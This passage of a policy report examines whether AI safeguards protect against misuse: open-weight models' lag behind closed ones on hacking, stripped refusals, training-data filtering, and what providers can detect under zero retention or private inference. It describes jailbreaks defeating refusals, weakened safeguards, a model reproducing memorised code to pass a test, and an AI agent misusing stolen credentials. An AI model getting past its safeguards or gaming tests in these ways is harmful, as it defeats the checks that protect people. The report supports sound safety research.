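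The kind of harm also matters. Guerette and Bowers's averages are useful for common offences, because preventing most of these is a clear success even if some move elsewhere. The same reasoning could apply to scams or amateur hacking. That reasoning is much less reassuring for biological weapons, because the few people who would seriously try to make one are the least likely to stop after a refusal.

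Finally, criminologists can check whether burglars have moved by counting burglaries on the surrounding streets, but nobody can count the conversations people have with models on private computers. A scam or a piece of malware also rarely shows which model helped to produce it. Providers can see the refusal and sometimes the user's return, as OpenAI did in the Japanese case, but not what happens in between.

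An experiment could fill part of that gap without involving criminals. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless task, set a chatbot to refuse it, and record who gave up, who rephrased the request and who found another model. They could vary how firmly the chatbot refused and how much they paid volunteers for finishing. Volunteers risk nothing by carrying on and may not care much about the result, so the rates would not apply directly to determined misusers. But if few volunteers switched even with a good reward and plenty of time, it would be hard to argue that blocked users automatically move to other models.

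## How capable are the open models they can move to?

By most recent estimates, the best open-weight models can do roughly what the best closed models could do four to seven months earlier. A blocked user who moves to one loses the newest abilities but keeps most of the older ones.

This limits what a closed model's safeguards can achieve. Suppose a new closed model can help with three kinds of attack, and the best open model can already help with the first. If the safeguards block all three, someone willing to switch to the open model can still get help with the first. If another open model can help with the second by June, the safeguards will from then on deny that person help with only the third, even if nobody ever defeats them.

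They may still stop people who don't move, but someone who does only has to wait until open models catch up.

The lag is useful if defenders use it to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes it as a chance to do so, with help from the best closed models, before attackers may get the same abilities without the safeguards. A software company can find and fix many flaws in five months, but that is a short time to develop a vaccine, so the same lag probably helps less against biological weapons.

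### How long is the lag?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

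"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months.

Epoch gives two reasons why even its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best ones. The second reason matters little here, since people who want to misuse a model can't use an unreleased one.

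UK AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to those for an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

The lag was longer in a simulated attack on a company network, where a model has to carry out many steps in order. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than UK AISI's overall range of four to seven months. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

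Other estimates fall mostly in the same range. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), matched the model to one from December 2025 overall but to one from February 2026 on hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of a 5.7-month lag on hacking. The shortest lag is in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses a different general index, from the company Artificial Analysis.

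Two later estimates cover GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's hacking index. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, put the lag at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

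| Source of the estimate, 2026 | Field | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best one available each day | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
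| NIST, in The Straits Times | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

CAISI found that open models lag less on hacking than overall, while Epoch found that they lag more. Epoch and NIST also disagree about the same model. A two- or three-month difference between these figures may therefore reflect only the choice of tests, and the figures are too rough to show whether the lag has changed since the spring.

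A lag in months also doesn't show how much worse the open model is. On the index that yaroslavvb used, GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 matched that score, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. If closed models suddenly improve faster, a blocked user loses more by moving to an open model, even if the lag in months stays the same. Two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI has seen came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. UK AISI cautioned that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will match them.

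### Why a general index can mislead

A general index averages many abilities, but most kinds of harm need only a few of them, and GLM-5.2's results vary greatly from test to test. It showed no lag on the graduate-level science questions CAISI gave it, scoring 91.4 percent against 90.9 for Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than any it matched overall. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7.

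Part of the contrast may arise because developers can't tune a model to a test they haven't seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them often use outside hosts, which may serve a degraded version of an open model.

The science result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could help make a weapon as well as Opus 4.8 could. The questions are multiple-choice, and a person in a laboratory would need help with practical problems that these questions don't test. None of the estimates in the table measures the lag for biological weapons, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results.

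Open models may not lag behind closed ones at all for easier kinds of harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison by the Israeli firm A Security, which planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of several new web applications and gave seven models the same leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the vulnerabilities in every run, more than any of the five closed models. GLM-5.3 found 86 percent per run, the same as the best closed model.

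The test included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic. Refusals may also have lowered some of the closed models' scores. But once a task is easy enough for several open models, a better closed model has little room to improve on them. The safeguards on closed models then do very little to stop anyone willing to switch to an open one. This is presumably already true of most scam emails and propaganda.

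### Kimi K3 and the simulated network

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to test whether an open model could match the newest closed ones. It was then available only as a hosted service. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

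UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 initial access to the simulated company network that UK AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. The network has about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six and seven.

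With only one success in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. A low success rate matters more if the attacker wants to break into one particular company, because his failures may well alert it. If any company will do, he can try ten similar networks, and a 10 percent chance at each would give him about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

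Most real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path that its designers built in for the attacker. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but only if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. The institutes gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most capable models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

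Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks in these tests. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure ability alone, but the public can't use those models in that state. The difference between 28.5 and 17 therefore overstates what a blocked user loses by moving to an open model, because a closed model that refuses at the first step is less useful to him than an open one that usually stalls halfway.

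### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed part of this gap within weeks. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 on V8 flaws. The model produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). On this test, an open model had nearly matched one of April's two jumps about four months later.

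These results aren't directly comparable with those for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14 percent of Anthropic's attempts, while the best models in the joint assessment succeeded on about half of the flaws. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to portray open models as dangerous, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how close a rival has come to one of its own best-known models.

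GLM-5.3 was weaker at long attacks. The AI security firm Irregular tests models on scenarios in which each stage depends on the one before. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was technically comparable to closed models on limited tasks but completed none of these scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had first seen similar progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model released eight months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a different test.

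Results from Irregular and UK AISI both suggest that open models catch up faster on single technical tasks than on whole operations. This helps skilled attackers most, because they can plan the operation themselves and use the model for the parts it does well, whereas beginners need the model to do the planning too.

Some of GLM-5.3's successes may also overstate its ability. In another of Irregular's tests, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code that it reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Such recall would not help an attacker who used the model on a company's private software. But Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it may not much change how open and closed models compare.

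Open-source software is a valuable target, and its developers often publish a security fix before users receive the update, which gives anyone who reads the fix a clue to the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 result in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The preparation window helps little here unless software makers use it to deliver fixes faster.

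### What it costs to move

The main obstacle to running the best open models at home is hardware, mostly memory. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, while a powerful home graphics card has about 32 gigabytes. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which few individuals own.

Smaller models can run on a home computer, but they are further behind the best models. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of any kind within a year or less. A misuser who uses only his own computer may therefore have to wait longer than the four to seven months in most estimates.

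Renting access to an open model removes most of the hardware cost and much of the need for technical skill. A host buys the chips, installs the model, keeps it running and spreads the cost over many customers. The user opens an account, sends requests much as he would to a closed model, and pays only for what he uses.

Moving may even save him money. UK AISI compared the cost of one run of the simulated network attack, limited to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack, so its price isn't directly comparable. But on tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

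The host can still monitor and ban him. He can avoid some of this by renting an empty machine in a data centre and installing the model himself, but that takes more skill. Hosts also vary in quality. A Security had to specify which company served DeepSeek's model after earlier runs through another provider went badly.

An attacker needs the skill to choose a target and notice when the model has gone wrong, as well as to run it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. The person who spent those 20 minutes probably knew which flaws to choose and could tell whether the exploit worked. A novice could easily spend weeks on the same job.

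### Does removing the refusals make a model worse?

Stripping a model of its refusals may also damage its other abilities. Anthropic tested this on a copy of GLM-5.3. Kumari reports that Anthropic weakened the copy's refusals and that the copy could still perform most of its normal tasks. It may still have lost some ability, and a small loss on each step could add up in a long attack. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 don't settle the question, because CAISI tested no stripped versions.

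Misusers may not need to remove an open model's safeguards to get help with hacking. GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten exploit-writing tasks on which CAISI checked its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that CAISI wrote with a clearly stated harmful purpose. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It was less strict about biology, answering sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on misuse because they don't account for what a version with its safeguards removed would do.

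### Testing the worst case before release

People can alter an open model, so testing the published version may understate the danger. To account for this, a developer can train a copy to cause harm before releasing the weights and compare it with models people can already get. OpenAI did this with its open-weight model in 2025.

To test a model before releasing its weights, the developer trains a copy to comply with harmful requests and to do as well as possible at dangerous tasks, as a capable attacker might. The developer then gives the copy the same tests as other available models. If the copy is no better than those models, releasing the original has little marginal risk, meaning it adds little to the risk that already exists. If the copy is much better, the developer can still keep the weights private. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls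 this kind of testing crucial for open releases, and ranks audits with full access to the model as one of the two most important techniques.

The result depends heavily on which models the developer chooses for comparison. Even if the retrained copy is only as good as a closed model that thousands of people use every day, the closed model may have classifiers and staff who ban abusers, and the open one will have neither. For a user whom those safeguards would block, the fair comparison is with the best open model.

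Even with that comparison, danger can rise gradually. If each new open model is 5 percent better at some dangerous task than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little. After 15 such releases, the best open model would be about twice as good at that task as the first.

The weights also stay in circulation after the test ends, so attackers may later find better ways to retrain the model or spend more on running it. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of hacking task the model could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human working time, according to The Decoder. A developer that tests with a small budget may therefore seriously underestimate the worst case.

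Developers can also release a model in stages and watch how people use it before they publish the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, which left four days to act on it. Z.ai's two-week delay was only slightly longer than Moonshot's planned gap of up to 11 days, and it doesn't seem to have made GLM-5.3's safeguards strong. Irregular met no refusals, and Anthropic got past the safeguards with relatively simple methods.

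### Can protection survive a download?

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Researchers have tried two ways to build more durable safeguards into the weights.

The more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The developer filters the text it has collected and discards, for example, documents that would help someone make a biological weapon. An attacker who obtains the finished model can't restore that knowledge just by training the model to stop refusing requests. They have to find suitable material and teach it to the model themselves.

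UK AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, found that filtering a model's training data can be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, without a significant loss of performance. Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

The tenfold figure is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from a comparison with weak defences. The second approach, tamper-resistant training, aims to suppress harmful abilities in a finished model and make them hard to restore. UK AISI says people can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

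Any filter makes mistakes on this much text, so some dangerous documents get through and some harmless ones are removed. UK AISI notes that filtering can also lower the quality of the data. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all said they looked into filtering some harmful content, but they haven't published enough for outsiders to tell how well their methods work.

A filtered model may also be able to use dangerous information that a user gives it. If the user pastes in a technical paper or connects the model to a search engine, the model's general scientific ability may be enough to explain the material. A novice would still have to find the right documents first, which is a real obstacle but a smaller one than a model that can't help at all. UK AISI lists teaching models false information about harmful topics as another idea that needs research. The errors could mislead students with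 honest questions as well as novices trying to cause harm.

Filtering training data, like blocking, hinders honest users less in biology than in hacking. A model trained without text about software flaws would be bad at repairing them, and developers are unlikely to give up an ability that so many customers pay for.

Filtering also affects only the models whose developers use it. A blocked user can choose among all the open models in circulation, including older ones, and he needs only one that can provide the information he wants. If all but one leading developer filtered their data well, he could still use the remaining developer's model.

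## What can a provider still detect when use is encrypted or unlogged?

A provider can usually still block a single harmful request when none of its staff can read the text, because a classifier can run wherever the model runs. But it tends to lose the record of earlier requests, which it needs to recognise a harmful project spread over many conversations or link several accounts to one person. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began offering business customers systems that compare conversations without showing them to the providers' staff. There is little evidence yet of how much these systems catch.

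### Four kinds of privacy

Services that call themselves encrypted or private differ greatly in what the provider can see.

Encryption in transit scrambles text as it travels between the user's device and the provider's servers. Nobody in between can read it, but the provider unscrambles it on arrival, so this encryption doesn't weaken any of the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company also encrypts the data it stores. That protects customers if someone steals a disk, but it doesn't prevent OpenAI from reading the data unless the customers control the keys.

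Zero data retention limits only what the provider keeps, while private inference also hides the text from the provider during processing. A model running on the user's own device sends the provider nothing.

| Safeguard | Encryption in transit | Zero data retention | Private inference | Model on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works | Works | Works | Works until someone removes it |
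| Automatic blocking | Works | Works | Works if the sealed hardware includes a classifier | Only if the user leaves it on |
| Human review | Works | Only of flagged abuse images, or if the customer shares the text | Only if the user shares the text or the design allows exceptions | None |
| Comparison across conversations | Works | Only with a separate store of logs | Only if the sealed system keeps a memory | None |
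| Reports to the police | Possible | Possible for abuse images, hard for anything else | Hard without the text | None |

### What zero data retention hides

OpenAI normally keeps business customers' requests and the replies for up to 30 days to investigate abuse. It exempts customers it approves for zero data retention, who then become responsible for making sure their own users follow its rules. Personal ChatGPT plans, including paid ones, don't qualify for this exemption (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*).

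Classifiers still check these customers' requests, so the requests that are hard to detect are those that look harmless individually. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

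Suppose that one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and that attackers are ten times as likely as other people to ask each of five questions. A classifier that processes only one of the questions can raise the estimated probability that the user is an attacker to about one in 10,000, which is far too low to justify blocking anyone. A system that can link all five questions to the same person can raise it to about one in two, if the questions are independent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an honest security tester who asks one of these questions will probably ask the others too.

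A change in the pattern of requests may also be the only sign that someone is using a stolen key. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### Logs that the provider's staff can't read

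Anthropic predicted that its 30-day storage rule for its strongest models would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic opened a public test of an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer still has to keep 30 days of prompts and replies, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys. Metz reports that the cloud company uses Anthropic's software to run occasional 15-minute scans of this data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If a scan finds any, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversations. Anthropic also gets an alert, but can't open the data.

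The alternative doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions with Anthropic's managed agents, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

The temporary offer of zero retention on Fable is for customers' internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the real-time classifiers still apply and that Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, for example in response to misuse. The offer excludes Mythos, the less restricted version available only to approved partners. Most members of Anthropic's verification programme for security work must also accept retention.

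OpenAI has been rolling out its equivalent, Private Safety Processing, since September, but so far only to a small group of companies, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Automated systems compare related conversations and send OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem they find. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to share the text.

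OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models. In the milder version, it stores the customer's conversations in encrypted form, and its staff can't read them unless the law requires it. In the stricter version, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. OpenAI promises written notice before it does either, which is fair to customers but would also give someone misusing the models a chance to stop or move elsewhere.

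### When the customer is the investigator

Both companies' systems leave the customer to do most of the investigating. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that zero retention shifts the burden of forensic work but doesn't remove it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) similarly says that the customer now needs someone to deal with the alerts.

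Alerting the customer should work well when a thief or a rogue employee misuses a company's account. The company wants to know about the misuse, and its security team can probably tell an approved test from an attack more easily than Anthropic's staff could. Alerts work badly when the customer itself is the misuser, because a front company that had passed the approval process would receive the alerts about its own operation and could explain them away.

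The provider would still get its own alert in that case and could close the account, but it couldn't read the conversation first. That matters because many flags are false. In the earlier example of two classifiers in a row, more than half of the remaining flags were on innocent people. A provider that can't check them has to cut off some honest customers or believe some dishonest ones. Anthropic says human review still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms.

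A long campaign may also be hard to see as a whole. Anthropic hasn't said how long a period its scans cover, and they can't cover activity older than the stored logs. A scan of one customer's storage would miss a campaign that used keys stolen from several customers, unless Anthropic compared alerts across customers.

### How private inference works

Private inference relies on a sealed area inside a server's chips, which engineers call a trusted execution environment. A typical exchange has four steps:

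1. The server sends the user's device a report, signed by the hardware, with a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The device checks the report, then encrypts the user's prompt so that only the sealed area can decrypt it.
3. In some designs, another company relays the prompt. The relay can see the user's internet address but not the text, and the AI company doesn't see the address.
4. The chip decrypts the prompt inside the sealed area, the model writes its answer there, and the answer goes back to the user in encrypted form.

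In *Private AI*, Sun and Guzzo (2026), who work at TikTok, describe the isolation and the signed report from the company's point of view. The relay is part of Apple's service, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post that compares several designs. Apple uses Fastly and Cloudflare to run the relay.

Apple sends the harder tasks from its AI features to a private inference system, Meta uses one for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google has one as well. OpenAI was testing private inference with a closed group in November 2026. Smaller companies also sell it. NEAR AI, for example, hosts popular open-weight models on sealed Nvidia and Intel hardware (Jones, 2025, *Startups bet on encrypted AI to win over privacy-wary users*).

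### Detection inside the sealed area

A classifier can run in the sealed area alongside the model. Meta already does this in WhatsApp, where a second model in sealed hardware checks whether message summaries meet the company's standards. In principle, a developer could do the same to screen conversations for help with weapons or hacking, and block a reply before the user sees it, without anybody reading them.

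Banning users is harder to reconcile with privacy than blocking individual replies. On an ordinary service, the provider might notice a user's first few dozen blocked requests and close the account. If a sealed system keeps no record of blocked requests, a persistent user can keep trying until one gets through.

The system could instead count blocked requests for each account and release only the count. The provider could then ban the accounts with the most blocked requests while learning little about honest users. But the service must know which account each request comes from, and some designs deliberately hide this. OpenPCC's developers, who are proposing a standard for private inference, argue on the Cloud Security Alliance website that users must stay anonymous so that nobody can target them.

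Developers would also learn about new jailbreaks more slowly. With ordinary logs, they can study successful attempts and retrain the classifier to stop them. In a fully sealed system they can't see those attempts, so they have to rely on their own testers, bounties and what people publish.

An operator could build in an exception for dangerous cases. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI described its long-term plans for ChatGPT. Under those plans, fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks might ever reach a small team of human reviewers. This would preserve some human review and some reports to the police.

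The post expresses scepticism because a provider that can see messages matching certain criteria could later widen those criteria, and users would find this hard to detect. People can use the signed report to tell which software is running only if they can match the fingerprint to source code they have inspected, and neither Apple nor Meta had made this fully possible when the post appeared. The security firm Trail of Bits warned Meta that changing a single instruction could be enough to add a backdoor.

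Researchers broke the hardware protections of Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips with less than $1,000 of equipment, though they needed physical access to the machines. Sealed hardware makes it much harder to read users' conversations, but users still have to trust the chip makers and whoever controls the building.

### What happened when Meta encrypted its messages

Messaging is the closest comparable case for which there are figures. In December 2023, Meta began to encrypt personal chats on Messenger end to end by default, so only the participants' devices can decrypt them. Before then, Meta could scan those chats for child abuse images.

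Reports from all sources to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Encryption may have contributed to the drop, but these totals alone don't show how much abuse it hid.

But the centre had also begun to let companies combine many reports about one widely shared item into a single report. It counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024, so the fall in incidents was about 7 million, or 19 percent. More than half of the apparent drop came from the new way of counting. Encryption plausibly explains much of the remaining 7 million, since Meta had been by far the largest source of reports, but two annual totals aren't enough to separate the effect of encryption from changes in companies' detection methods or in what people shared.

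Many reports concern the same images, and some are about people who shared an image out of outrage, so a fall of 7 million incidents does not mean that the police lost 7 million useful leads. But one lost report might have led them to a child who was still being abused.

Providers can still make some reports when messages are encrypted. WhatsApp, which finished encrypting its messages end to end in 2016, sent the centre more than a million reports in 2023. WhatsApp can scan material outside the encrypted messages, such as profile photos, and users can report messages they have received.

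A private AI service is better placed to block misuse than an encrypted messaging service, because the model runs in the provider's own data centre and a classifier can run beside it, while encrypted messages are readable only on the users' phones. But a messaging service can hear from people who receive threats or abusive images, and a chatbot conversation has no recipient who could report it. Abuse images are also easier to recognise than requests for help with an attack, because software can match copies of a known image, whereas those requests are usually new text.

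### The case against keeping logs

Most of what a provider stores about its users is unrelated to misuse. If 1,000 of 100 million conversations are malicious, as in the earlier example, a provider that logs everything keeps 99,999 harmless conversations for each malicious one. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and companies paste in code and contracts.

Whoever holds these records can misuse them, thieves can steal them, and courts can demand them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that a lawsuit between the New York Times and OpenAI compelled the company to produce 20 million user chats. The case is about copyright, and presumably very few of the people who wrote those chats were involved in it. A court can order a company to hand over stored data even if the company has promised not to look at it, so the makers of OpenPCC conclude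 that prompts must not be stored at all.

Internal controls reduce the risk of abuse by staff. Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read its retained business conversations, and it records each access in a log the reviewers can't alter. But these controls don't protect the conversations from a court order, and customers have to rely on the company's own account of how the controls work.

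Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see certain documents. Anthropic found that many of them understood the reasons for its 30-day logging rule but still had difficulty using models that required it. If the best closed models require logging, such customers may run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no provider can detect anything. A strict logging rule can therefore reduce how much use is monitored.

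The privacy argument is strongest for ordinary conversations with models that add little to what a criminal could do anyway. It is weaker for the few models that can run a long attack by themselves, since an unlogged session may be part of a break-in. Anthropic's policy roughly follows this distinction by requiring data retention only for its strongest models.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that encryption and sealed hardware can improve both safety and privacy. This is plausible for customers who would otherwise have no monitoring across conversations, but for those whose use is currently fully logged and reviewed by humans, a sealed system would almost certainly catch less misuse.

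### What the compromises miss

One proposal is to check text on the user's device before it is encrypted. Apple announced a similar scheme for photos in 2021, which would have compared pictures bound for its cloud storage with known child abuse images. Critics objected that governments could force the company to look for other material, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. A check on the device could stop most ordinary users of a locked-down phone, but people who control their own computers can remove it, so it is least effective against determined misusers.

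Providers can also look at metadata, information about a request other than its content. They may know when a user opened an account, how they pay, how many requests they send and from where. Apple's private system passes along eight bits for fraud detection, enough to sort requests into 256 groups, but Apple doesn't disclose what they contain.

Metadata is most useful against people who work in bulk. A thousand accounts opened in an hour look suspicious whatever their users ask, and so does a company's API key that suddenly sends requests all night from another country. But a patient novice who asks a few questions a day about a toxin has the same metadata as a student revising for an exam.

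User reports miss nearly everything a person does alone with a chatbot, unless a relative or colleague sees the screen. They work better inside companies, where an employee's manager or security team may notice something wrong.

The most promising compromise is probably a sealed system that would keep an encrypted history for each account, compare new requests with old ones and release an alert only when the pattern looked dangerous. As Gogia says, a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something. A thief or a court would also want that history, so its protection depends on who holds the encryption keys.

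After an alert, the provider could ask the user to unlock the relevant conversations or lose the account. Most honest users could clear themselves this way, though some would understandably refuse to show a stranger their medical questions or a client's documents. A guilty user would leave. The provider would have stopped serving him, but it would know little more than before and have hardly anything to tell the police.

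All of these measures work only if the operator wants to use them. A private service that hosts open-weight models could put a classifier in its sealed hardware, but it sells privacy and may see little reason to. Someone who runs a model at home can avoid every check. Evidence against such people must come from what they do outside the conversation, for example when a scam email reaches a spam filter, an intruder sets off a network alarm or a chemical supplier questions an order.

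## How can the protective value of a bypassable safeguard be measured?

The protective value of a safeguard is the harm that would happen without it minus the harm that happens with it. A bypassable safeguard may still avert harm, because bypassing it takes time that some people don't have. Researchers have worked out a reasonable way to estimate the difference, but most of the numbers required are missing, and the estimate depends heavily on what a blocked user could turn to instead.

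### What refusal and bypass rates leave out

A refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, and it gives every request the same weight. Suppose a project needs 20 answers, 19 of which are in library textbooks. A model that refuses to give those 19 but gives the last one has a refusal rate of 95 percent, even though it has supplied the only answer the person couldn't find elsewhere. Refusing only the last request might have stopped the project, but the refusal rate would be 5 percent.

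A different problem with a bypass rate is that it doesn't measure how long a safeguard delays people. If every tester eventually gets past the safeguard, the rate is 100 percent whether they needed ten minutes or ten weeks.

Neither rate measures what the person does with the answer. A refusal prevents no harm if the person would still succeed with a search engine and a textbook, or would have failed even with the model's full help. Safeguards avert harm only among people for whom the model's help would have made the difference, and we cannot identify those people by counting refusals.

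### The AI Security Institute's five steps

In February 2025 the British government proposed a procedure for judging safeguards, in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It has five steps:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, against which kinds of people and on what assumptions.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop a person who has access from getting harmful help, some keep the person out altogether, and some keep the other measures working as new attacks appear.
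3. It gathers evidence from red teams, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks, and has outsiders collect or check some of it.
4. It plans when to test again.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, writes down why, and shows the reasoning to outsiders who can criticise it.

The first step is the biggest improvement on a bare refusal rate because it requires the developer to say whom it is trying to stop. But the institute suggests deriving these requirements from a company's usage policy, so a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. The institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have examined, so no current safeguard could meet that requirement, and a developer that took it literally would fail at step five every time.

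The developer needs to know how much bypassing it can tolerate. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) addresses this question and offers the safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one possible answer.

### From testers' hours to a curve

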